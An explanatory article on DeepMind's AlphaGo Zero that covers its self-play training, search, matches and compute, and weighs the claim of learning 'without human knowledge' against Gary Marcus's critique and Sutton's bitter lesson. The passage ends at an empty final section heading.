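# AlphaGo Zero and the claim of mastering Go "without human knowledge"

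## What did AlphaGo Zero do, and what was it given?

AlphaGo Zero is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced it in October 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program had reached superhuman strength through self-play, learning only from games against itself. It won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

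In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones that the opponent surrounds are removed, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. White receives a fixed bonus, called komi, for moving second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 10^170, with roughly 250 moves available at each turn. Chess programs had beaten champions by looking far ahead and scoring the positions they reached with a formula written by experts. Nobody managed to write a good formula for Go, where the worth of a stone can depend on the whole board. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* (2020) that the strongest Go program in 2000 lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves. From 2006, a new kind of lookahead called Monte Carlo tree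 search (MCTS) raised programs to strong amateur level, but progress then stalled.

Three versions of AlphaGo came before Zero. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), experts at the time had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

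All three earlier systems started from human games. For AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from expert play to predict the expert's next move, then improved it through self-play. Silver told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the human data had been "an expedient step", and that he gave pure self-play about even odds of matching the earlier systems. In about one game in five, AlphaGo Lee misjudged a position and kept misjudging it for tens of moves, which the team called a delusion. More self-play let the system find and correct these errors. Silver reasoned that if this worked for a strong program with a few weaknesses, it might also work from a random start.

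How much the result shows depends on what "human knowledge" covers. It can mean *human data*, which is records of human behaviour used for training, such as expert games. It can mean *domain knowledge*, the facts about a particular task that people supply by hand, such as the rules of Go or the symmetry of its board. It can also include *built-in structure*, the design choices that people make and the program does not learn, including the network's architecture, the search procedure and the learning rule. AlphaGo Zero had no human data, a few pieces of domain knowledge and a great deal of built-in structure. DeepMind's own wording varied in which of these it ruled out. In the company's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented the program as a step towards superhuman performance "with no human input". The paper's abstract makes the narrower claim that the program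 used no human data or guidance, and no domain knowledge "beyond game rules".

### The training loop

The program combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and the seven positions before it, and produces two outputs. One is p, a list of probabilities over the 361 points and the option to pass. The other is v, a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The network's adjustable weights, θ, start with random values, so p and v are worthless at first.

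MCTS looks ahead by repeatedly extending and evaluating the most promising lines of play. Each pass, called a simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes v in the average it stores for each move along the path. AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts, the fast and mostly random games that older programs played to the end to evaluate such positions.

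For each move the tree stores a prior probability P (copied from p), a visit count N and an average value Q. At every step of a simulation the search picks the move with the highest score on this rule:

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits from some position, 96 to move A and 4 to move B. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.1, and their average values so far are 0.50 and 0.45. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/97, about 0.56. B scores 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.65. The search therefore tries B next, despite its lower probability and average value, because four visits are little evidence of how good the move is. If B's average stayed at 0.45, it would get five visits in a row before A's score overtook it again. If those visits led to better positions than expected, B's average would rise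 and the search would keep visiting it.

After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, π is proportional to the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that, the program plays the most-visited move. If the search in the example had stopped at 100 visits early in a game, π would be 0.96 for A and 0.04 for B, compared with the network's 0.6 and 0.1. The program also adds random noise to the prior probabilities at the start of each search, so that it may try any legal move.

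Both sides play this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply a winner, z: +1 from the winner's side, −1 from the loser's. Every position in the game becomes a training example with its π and z attached. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises bad forecasts. If v is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the term is 0.64. The middle term is smallest when p equals π. For moves A and B it is about 0.58, and it would fall to about 0.17 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term discourages large weights. DeepMind set its constant c, which is different from the one in the search rule, to 0.0001.

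Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it becomes the new best network and generates the self-play games, in batches of 25,000.

That loss contains no human moves. The network improves because the search probabilities π usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities p. Each round of training moves p towards π, so the next search starts from a better network. Training also moves the network's forecast of the winner towards the actual result, z.

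Researchers had good reason to expect this to fail. Self-play was notorious for going in circles, with a program forgetting old lessons as it learned new ones, and DeepMind's first attempts were also unstable. In a public question-and-answer session in October 2017, Silver credited the search for the final version's stability, saying it improves the play so much at each step that simple updates suffice. Thomas Anthony, an outside researcher who had worked on a nearly identical algorithm, gave some support for this in the same session. He wrote that training stayed stable without the added noise, without the board symmetries, and with an entirely new set of games each round. He also credited the tree search, but as his best explanation rather than something he had proved.

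### Two runs and two matches

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. The first run lasted about 3 days and produced 4.9 million games, using a network of 20 residual blocks. A residual block is a group of layers that adds its output to its input, a design from image recognition. The second run lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games, using a network of 40 blocks.

The 3-day program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. At 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match with Lee Sedol, including two hours of thinking time for each player. The 40-day program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 under the same conditions.

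Silver and colleagues also held a tournament at five seconds a move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Network design | Hardware for playing | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | Two convolutional networks | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | Two convolutional networks | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
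| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start | Yes | One residual network | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | No | One residual network | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Zero's 327-point rating lead over Master implies that it should win about 87% of their games, close to the 89% it won in the long match. The ratings need some care, because programs trained by self-play tend to look too strong when they mostly play closely related programs. The team therefore tied the scale to AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Silver also warned that AlphaGo is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. DeepMind had ended AlphaGo's public matches in May 2017, before it announced Zero, so the claim that Zero is "superhuman" is inferred from its wins over programs that had beaten the best humans. That inference is safe because Zero won by such large margins.

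After 3 hours of training, the program chased captures greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones would live or die. It arrived at standard corner sequences that professionals use, known as joseki, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. Yet it was late to understand ladders, chases in which one side's stones run diagonally across the board towards capture. Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons. If the program had somehow absorbed the human curriculum, it would probably have learned them earlier.

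### Which comparison isolates human data?

The famous 100–0 score is weak evidence on this point because AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in its network, search, inputs and training method all at once. Silver and colleagues measured what the network design contributed by training four networks on one fixed set of self-play games. Each network used either plain convolutional or residual layers, and either separate networks for p and v or a single combined one. Residual layers added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added around 600 more. A 1,200-point lead means winning about 999 games in 1,000. If the gain carried over to a program trained on human games, the new architecture alone could have produced something near a 100–0 result.

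A much closer control is a network with Zero's architecture that the team trained on human games from KGS, an online Go server. It learned to predict the human player's move and the winner, and it played with the same kind of search as Zero. It was stronger than Zero at first, but Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

The KGS-trained network lost to the self-play network even though it was better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it picked the human's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network after 3 days. The self-play network, which was trained without human games, was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (A sentence in the manuscript attributes the lower error to the KGS-trained network, but the table of errors shows the reverse.)

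This comparison holds the architecture fixed and changes the source of the training data, but the training also differed in other ways. The KGS network was trained to give a probability of 1 to the move the human played, whereas Zero learned from the probabilities a search assigned across possible moves. The team also gave the part of the loss for predicting game results only a hundredth of its usual weight, to stop the KGS network from memorising them. And the KGS network had no chance to improve by playing. The experiment shows that self-play alone beats imitation alone, though Silver added that imitation alone had done surprisingly well.

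The closest test of whether human games help or harm a program that then trains by self-play is AlphaGo Master. Master used the same learning algorithm, architecture and search algorithm as Zero but started from human data, and it lost to Zero 89–11. Training time probably does not explain the loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), the paper on Zero's successor AlphaZero, which played chess, shogi and Go, states in a footnote that Master and Zero were both trained for a hundred times longer than AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee. But Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted input features and rollouts. The human data, the features or the rollouts could have held Master back, and the match result cannot separate their effects.

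The evidence establishes that human data was unnecessary for superhuman Go. The Master match could be read as showing that human data is actively harmful, but that remains a guess. Running Zero's loop twice, once from random weights and once from the KGS-trained weights, with nothing else changed, would settle the question. A participant in the October 2017 session asked nearly the same thing, whether starting from AlphaGo Lee's play would lead to the same final strength or would "spoil" something, but Silver's reply dealt with another part of the question.

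### The domain knowledge that remained

Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did use. There are four items.

1. **The rules.** The search uses them to find the legal moves, to work out the position that follows each one, and to score finished games. Self-play games also stop after 722 moves.
2. **A scoring method.** Self-play and search use Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal system that yields a result even when the players have not settled their territories. Human scoring conventions do not. The evaluation matches used Chinese rules.
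3. **The shape of the board.** The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image, and its layers follow that grid.
4. **Symmetry.** A rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original, so DeepMind added all such copies to the training data and turned the board at random before each evaluation in the search. Swapping the colours changes nothing either, komi aside, so the network always sees the board from the side of the player to move.

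This is a short list by the standards of computer Go. Earlier programs excluded moves that fill in a player's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive, because such moves are nearly always terrible. Zero had to learn to avoid them. It also didn't receive the results of ladder searches, which earlier AlphaGo versions were given as inputs.

The team listed only what someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same general type. The list therefore omits MCTS, which passes from Go to chess unchanged, as well as the residual network and the search settings, which DeepMind tuned automatically on a preliminary run and again for the 40-day run. Yet general-purpose parts can still fit one task better than another. Silver, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that Go suits convolutional networks well because its rules are the same everywhere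 on the board and captures depend on neighbouring points, which matches how those networks process an image. The list is a fair account of domain knowledge, but it was not meant to cover built-in structure, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus focused on in his objection.

### Hardware for playing and hardware for training

The four TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks) mentioned in accounts of AlphaGo Zero are the hardware it played on, not the hardware it trained on. Silver and Hassabis's chart of falling power use, from AlphaGo Fan's 176 graphics processors (GPUs) to Zero's four TPUs, also compares the machines used for play. Master already needed only four TPUs. Julian Schrittwieser, another lead author, attributed that saving mainly to the combined network and its better training.

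Press coverage soon misdescribed the four TPUs as training hardware. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* made this mistake and quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praising the team for training the system "in 40 days, on four TPUs".

AlphaGo Zero's 3-day training run needed more than one machine. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, one machine running one search at a time would have taken about twelve years to play the run's 4.9 million games. Silver and colleagues report that adjusting the network's weights alone took 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers, but they do not give the number of machines that generated the games. *What we don't know*, a page of University of Alberta course notes, lists AlphaGo Zero's training hardware first among its unknowns.

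AlphaZero gives an idea of the likely split between self-play, training and match play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate its self-play games, 64 second-generation TPUs to train its networks, and then four TPUs to play its matches. For Go alone, self-play in the version of AlphaZero that DeepMind published in 2018 took roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours, which *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) cites as the reason to look for methods that need less computation.

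## Did it really learn without human knowledge?

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that DeepMind had put a great deal into the program before it played its first game, and that its success is a reason to build more structure into AI systems.

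### Marcus's argument

Marcus treats cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* is the agent's innate algorithms, *r* its innate formats for representing things, *k* its innate knowledge and *e* its experience. By "innate" he means acquired independently of learning, so in a program the word covers everything the programmers supply. In a true blank slate, *r* and *k* would be zero and *a* would be close to zero, perhaps a single operation for adjusting the network's weights in response to rewards, and everything else would have to come from experience.

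AlphaGo Zero's designers built in much that the program did not learn from self-play. Marcus lists the tree search, the convolutional layers (which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board), the special handling of rotations and reflections, the structure of the board, and the rules. He adds that the designers knew Go very well. Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors, and ten of the seventeen had worked on the original AlphaGo paper. Marcus concludes that AlphaGo illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

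The list shows that the program was not a blank slate. Showing that the built-in parts made it strong takes a comparison, and Marcus uses DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games. That system had no built-in rules, no tree search and no training data multiplied by symmetry. Its only game-specific inputs and outputs were the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, though it did use convolution. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed and never reported it. This is conjecture, based only on how easy the experiment would have been to run. His argument depends only on the weaker assumption that the unaltered Atari system could not have matched AlphaGo Zero. If that is true, he infers, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from its extra structure. The two systems also differed in network size and computation, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

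(Marcus uses "AlphaStar" as a collective name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. DeepMind later gave that name to a program for the video game StarCraft II, which has nothing to do with his argument.)

Go, chess and shogi are games of perfect information, meaning both players can see everything. Marcus also argues, more narrowly, that success in these games suggests the same methods would work in other two-player games without chance or hidden information. It is much weaker evidence that they would work for poker, for the board game Diplomacy, where players form coalitions, or for language.

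### What did DeepMind claim?

DeepMind disclosed the built-in parts in the paper, which lists the rules and the symmetries as domain knowledge and describes the search and the network in detail. The title is also true if "without human knowledge" means "without human games or strategy".

How broadly a reader takes the claim depends on which part of the paper they read. The title alone suggests that nobody needed to know anything about Go. The abstract makes an exception for the game rules but uses the phrase "*tabula rasa*" twice. The conclusion also allows for "basic rules" and omits the symmetries. Its last paragraph, however, makes clear that the team meant strategy, which AlphaGo Zero did have to find for itself. There, "Go knowledge" is what people have distilled from millions of games into "patterns, proverbs and books", much of which the program is said to have rediscovered.

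By Marcus's own definitions, "without human knowledge" is nearly right, but "*tabula rasa*" is wrong. He classes tree search under a and r, and the board and the rules under r. Only the symmetry handling goes partly under k, the variable for knowledge. (One could reasonably object that the rules of Go are facts about Go and belong under k.) He also accepts, based on two classic results in learning theory, that neither a nor r can be zero in any system that learns. Every learning algorithm suits some problems better than others, so no program could be a literal blank slate. The interesting disagreement is over how much structure a program needs and how specific to the task that structure has to be.

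Marcus complains that the conclusion does not hedge about scope. He is right about the conclusion, but the Methods section says the approach is "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". David Silver's more recent framing is easier to defend than the paper's title. In the abstract of a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, he contrasts an era of "human data" with one of "experience" and gives AlphaZero as an example of learning from experience.

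### How much of the strength comes from search?

Tree search is the most important item on Marcus's list, and DeepMind measured its effect during play. In the tournament at five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues also entered the raw network, which played the move it gave the highest probability. It reached 3,055 Elo, compared with 5,185 for the same network with search.

A gap of 2,130 points implies that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan (3,144) and about 2% against AlphaGo Lee (3,739). *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) puts top professionals at roughly 3,600 to 3,800. So the raw network was very strong but probably not superhuman, and the program's superhuman rating came from search.

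Even these figures understate the role of search, because the raw network had learned from it throughout training. The 3,055 rating was measured with search switched off only after training, so it doesn't show how strong the network would have been if it had trained without search.

The search is a method for using whatever the network and the rules can provide, not a form of knowledge about Go. The formula that picks the next move to explore has no terms for stones or territory. AlphaGo Zero used the same search at the start of training, when it played at random. If the search had contained knowledge of Go, the program should have played better than that.

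That method is still a human contribution. It assumes that the program can work out the consequences of a move exactly and that looking further ahead will improve its choice. Researchers also developed MCTS for Go before applying it elsewhere. Marcus is therefore right that people supplied much of what made the program superhuman, but their contribution was knowledge of how to solve a broad class of problems.

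### Removing the symmetries and the rules

Marcus predicted that DeepMind would be unlikely to have the same success if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. Later systems make it possible to test this prediction one piece of knowledge at a time.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) first removed the symmetries, from both AlphaZero's training and its search. Marcus mentions this change only for chess, where the symmetries do not hold, and treats it as a human judgement about what each game needs. But AlphaZero did not use them in Go either. It also used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise, which the team scaled to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero kept the rules, the tree search, the convolutional network and the board-shaped inputs.

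AlphaZero beat the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, and DeepMind (2018) later reported a similar win rate of 61%. Symmetry was evidently not necessary for that level of play, though using it may have reduced the computation needed for training. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero, but used half as many simulations per move.

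The rules were a bigger test. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero, which searches without a simulator of the game. A learned model takes over the work that the rules had done inside AlphaGo Zero's search tree. It has three parts:

- **Representation** turns the current board, along with recent positions, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
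- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, much like AlphaGo Zero's network.

To train the model, DeepMind takes a position from a game MuZero has played and feeds in the next five moves. It then adjusts all three parts to bring the predictions at each step closer to the search's probabilities and the game's result. The hidden state doesn't have to look like a Go board, as long as the predictions are good.

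In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network (16 residual blocks instead of 20). Although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, its learned model did as well as a perfect simulator when both were used for ten-second searches. This counts directly against Marcus's prediction. MuZero still had some help from the rules, since it received the legal moves for the actual position on the board and the result of each game. It also kept the tree search and the convolutional layers.

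Marcus had also predicted that a system for both board games and Atari would probably need more innate machinery than the separate systems had. The evidence from MuZero is mixed. It played all 57 games of the Atari benchmark and outscored R2D2, the previous leader, in 42 of them. To cover both kinds of game, it gained a dynamics model, a way of handling rewards that arrive during play, and a way of rescaling values. That is more machinery, as Marcus expected, but it replaced the game rules and is much less specific than they were. DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

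### Playing without search

Several strong players use no search during a game, but the way they were trained is consistent with Marcus's emphasis on search.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to estimate the value of each legal chess move. The network had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It was trained to match 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish 16, a chess engine that uses search. Human knowledge also entered through the positions, which came from 10 million human games, and through Stockfish's own network, which had learned from an earlier version that used human chess heuristics. The player also relied on Stockfish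 in some clearly won positions, because it would otherwise switch back and forth between different ways of winning.

In the same team's tests of AlphaZero's chess networks, search added fewer Elo points than it did in Go. The network that proposes moves had an Elo rating of 1,777 alone, and the full program reached 2,470 with 400 simulations. Draws compress Elo differences in chess, so the gaps in chess and Go are not directly comparable.

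Self-taught networks can learn much of what search finds. KataGo is an open-source Go program that extends the AlphaZero method. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) found that in contested middle-game positions, KataGo's network without search picked the same move as its 400-visit search 74% of the time. The move a strong amateur had played matched the search's choice 39.5% of the time.

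A network may also learn a kind of look-ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The researchers altered the network's internal activations for single squares and watched how its choice of move changed. In tactical positions, altering the activations for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect. The study followed only one line of play, so it could not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and handles information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how learned preferences can override the look-ahead when the network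 chooses a move.

So a program does not need a hand-written search to look ahead while it plays. (Marcus thinks people probably learn to look ahead.) But all these networks learned from data that search had produced. They show that training can transfer the benefits of search to a network, not that search was unnecessary.

A fairer test is a Go program that never searches, even in training. Liu and Wang built one, called QZero, using a method related to the one DeepMind used for Atari games. Its network estimates the value of every move and corrects each estimate using its estimates one move later. The first three attempts failed, with the network's outputs collapsing to identical values. Liu and Wang then added an opening phase in which the network learned from the final results of games, and the next three attempts all worked.

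After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached 5-dan on an online platform, a strong amateur rank that Liu and Wang equate to 2,000–2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, but they are comparing it with AlphaGo's network playing without search, at about 2,200. QZero is about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's raw network and 3,000 below the full program. It also kept several items on Marcus's list: a convolutional network nearly identical to AlphaGo Zero's, random rotations and reflections, and a filter that removes illegal moves.

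QZero gives some support to Marcus's assumption about the Atari system, since a close relative of that system did not start learning Go until it was modified. It doesn't show whether DeepMind had tried such an experiment and hidden it. It also doesn't show how far learning without search can go, because the program was still improving when Liu and Wang tested it and had used a tiny fraction of DeepMind's hardware. MuZero's designers ran a more controlled comparison in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. When they replaced the search-based training with Q-learning, the family of methods QZero belongs to, and kept the network size and amount of training the same, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

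### Replacing convolution and the learning rule

Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if a version of the program could do as well, with similar training time, without convolution or something that did the same job. Researchers have since replaced convolution, at least in chess. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a small transformer that beat AlphaZero's network by 485 Elo points when both played without search, using an eighth of the computation per move.

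The transformer still needed a suitable way to represent the board. Many standard methods assume that nearby items matter most to each other, which works well for words in a sentence but poorly for a bishop that attacks along a whole diagonal. Monroe and Chalmers used a more flexible method that learns how squares relate. Compared with labelling each square by its position, this raised the network's accuracy at predicting moves by 1.83 percentage points, more than they would expect from doubling its size. The training games also came from an AlphaZero-style program with search. So human design still helped, but in a different form. His bet was about Go, where convolution fits the game much better, so the chess result does not settle it.

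That leaves the learning rule, which even a system with almost no built-in knowledge would keep. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a system that finds one automatically. DiscoRL runs a population of agents on many games. A second neural network supplies the targets that each agent learns towards, and the system adjusts this network so that the agents score better. The result is a learning rule that nobody wrote by hand. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes the rule as matching or surpassing human-designed objectives on Atari and two other game benchmarks, Procgen and Crafter.

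People still designed the discovery procedure, the agents' convolutional networks and the selection of games. The search for a rule also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, estimates that an early version of the rule was learned from about 34 billion steps of experience across 57 Atari games. DiscoRL's benchmarks were video games, so it has not shown that a discovered rule could replace AlphaGo Zero's in Go.

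DiscoRL also shows that a system can depend less and less on human knowledge and still start with much that is innate. Marcus's argument does not distinguish innate knowledge from human knowledge. He had rejected the reply that evolution is just learning on a longer timescale, because evolution, natural or simulated, produces machinery with prior knowledge embedded in it. By that standard, a new agent that starts with DiscoRL's rule has plenty that is innate, but much of it did not come from a person.

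### Beyond perfect information

Marcus's narrower claim has held up better. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Self-play still works in such games, but systems tend to need other components around it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, which learns the hidden-information board game Stratego through self-play. It uses one transformer to arrange its 40 pieces before the game and another to move them.

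Marcus has since made the broader argument with newer examples. In 2018 he already regarded AlphaGo Zero as a hybrid of deep learning and symbolic methods (the tree search), close to what he had been advocating. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that leading AI companies are quietly moving towards such hybrids. He repeated the point in a 2026 interview with Antithesis, a software company, citing Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He doesn't think hybrids are enough, though. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises one for its efficiency but objects that it is purpose-built. He would prefer a general system that can work out what each occasion requires. MuZero can work out the rules of a game, but its designers still had to decide that it should search.

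## Does it support the bitter lesson, that computation beats built-in expertise?

Gary Marcus sees AlphaGo Zero's search as a reason to build more structure into AI. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward), draws nearly the opposite conclusion from search in Go. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise.

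### What Sutton wrote about Go

Sutton thinks the same pattern keeps recurring. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder progress. The breakthrough then comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, but far more computing power becomes available soon after a typical project ends.

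Go is Sutton's second example, after chess. He writes that researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and that this work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. He says self-play was also important, because programs used it to learn how to evaluate positions.

Sutton never names AlphaGo or AlphaGo Zero. He probably had DeepMind's programs in mind, since he says progress in Go came 20 years after chess, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later writers made the link explicit, including the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen, who cites AlphaZero in support of Sutton in his notes on the essay.

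Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" allows training on human data. In speech recognition, it counts learning from "huge training sets" as a win for computation, and those sets were recordings of people. By that standard, AlphaGo Lee already fits the bitter lesson, even though its training started with human games. AlphaGo Zero is evidence for a stronger claim, that computation can replace the human examples too.

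### Why both sides can claim the search

Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Marcus lists search among the things that AlphaGo Zero's designers built in. Both descriptions are accurate, because Sutton also wants people to build something in, but only "meta-methods" that let a program make its own discoveries. He would leave out what people have already discovered about space, objects or symmetries. Sutton and Marcus disagree about whether a program needs structure suited to its particular kind of problem.

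To win the point, Sutton would need to show that programs without the task-specific parts still get stronger with more computation. Marcus would need to show that removing structure causes a loss that more computation cannot repair, or that search helps only with a narrow family of problems that people have to pick out in advance.

Within Go, the evidence favors Sutton. AlphaZero dropped the symmetries and MuZero dropped the rules from its search tree, and neither played worse. Marcus's point about narrowness is harder to dismiss outside Go. AlphaGo Zero's search relied on a short list of legal moves, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and few real tasks have all three.

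Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human work had only moved to other parts of the system. People still design the network and the training procedure, label the data and build special chips. Convolution, for instance, is a human-designed way to recognise an object anywhere in an image. Brooks thought a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this for itself. His "better lesson" is to count everything a solution uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

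The objection about labelled data does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which used none, but the other objections do. Still, Brooks does not account for how much of the work can be reused. A formula for evaluating chess positions cannot be reused for Go, whereas DeepMind used the same search and training loop for both games. Sutton does not appear to have published a reply. A commenter on Brooks's blog thought both men were right and suggested building in constraints that rule out wrong solutions but not correct ones.

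### How much computation replaced the human games?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used to train AI, has estimated how many arithmetic operations were used to train each version of AlphaGo.

| Program | Estimated training operations | Compared with AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10^20 | 0.2 times |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1 |
| AlphaGo Master | 1.5 × 10^23 | 79 times |
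| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 3.4 × 10^23 | 179 times |

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists Master and Zero as the first AI models to pass 10^23 operations. Both used more than ten times as much computation as any earlier model.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for Zero. Its 40-block network uses about 34 billion operations to evaluate a position, so the 1,600 simulations for each move take about 5.4 × 10^13. At an assumed 200 moves a game, 29 million games contain 5.8 billion moves, which brings the total to 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Training the network on one position takes only about 10^11 operations, so nearly all the computation went into searching for moves during self-play.

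These estimates are uncertain. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computation as the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet. That implies about 1.5 × 10^23 operations for Zero, less than half of Epoch AI's figure, though OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 90% ranges of a factor of three in either direction for its most confident estimates and a factor of 31 for its most speculative. If the figures for Zero and Lee are both in the most confident category and their errors are independent, the 90% range for Zero's computation is 40 to 850 times Lee's.

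Estimates can differ even more depending on what they include. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 operations in one table, but another of its estimates is 3.7 × 10^22. The lower figure is close to what adjusting the network's weights would take, so it probably leaves out self-play.

The 179-fold difference also overstates the extra computation needed to replace human games, because Zero became much stronger than Lee. A better guide is the point at which Zero overtook the network with the same architecture that DeepMind had trained on human games, which took less than a day of the 3-day run. If the program played games at a steady rate, a day of that run used about 9 × 10^21 operations, roughly five times AlphaGo Lee's entire training. But that network only imitated human games, so the comparison doesn't show how much computation they might have saved a program that went on to train by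 self-play.

We can't get that number from Master either, although its training did start from human games. Andy Okun, reporting from AlphaGo's last public matches in 2017, wrote that Master had trained on self-play games from earlier versions of AlphaGo. It therefore also benefited from the computation DeepMind had already used for those versions.

AlphaGo Zero also doesn't fit neatly with the mechanism Sutton describes, the falling price of computation. OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over a period in which Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase. The rest came mainly from researchers paying for more chips to run in parallel, which is how DeepMind got so far ahead of Moore's law.

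### What Go expertise was still worth

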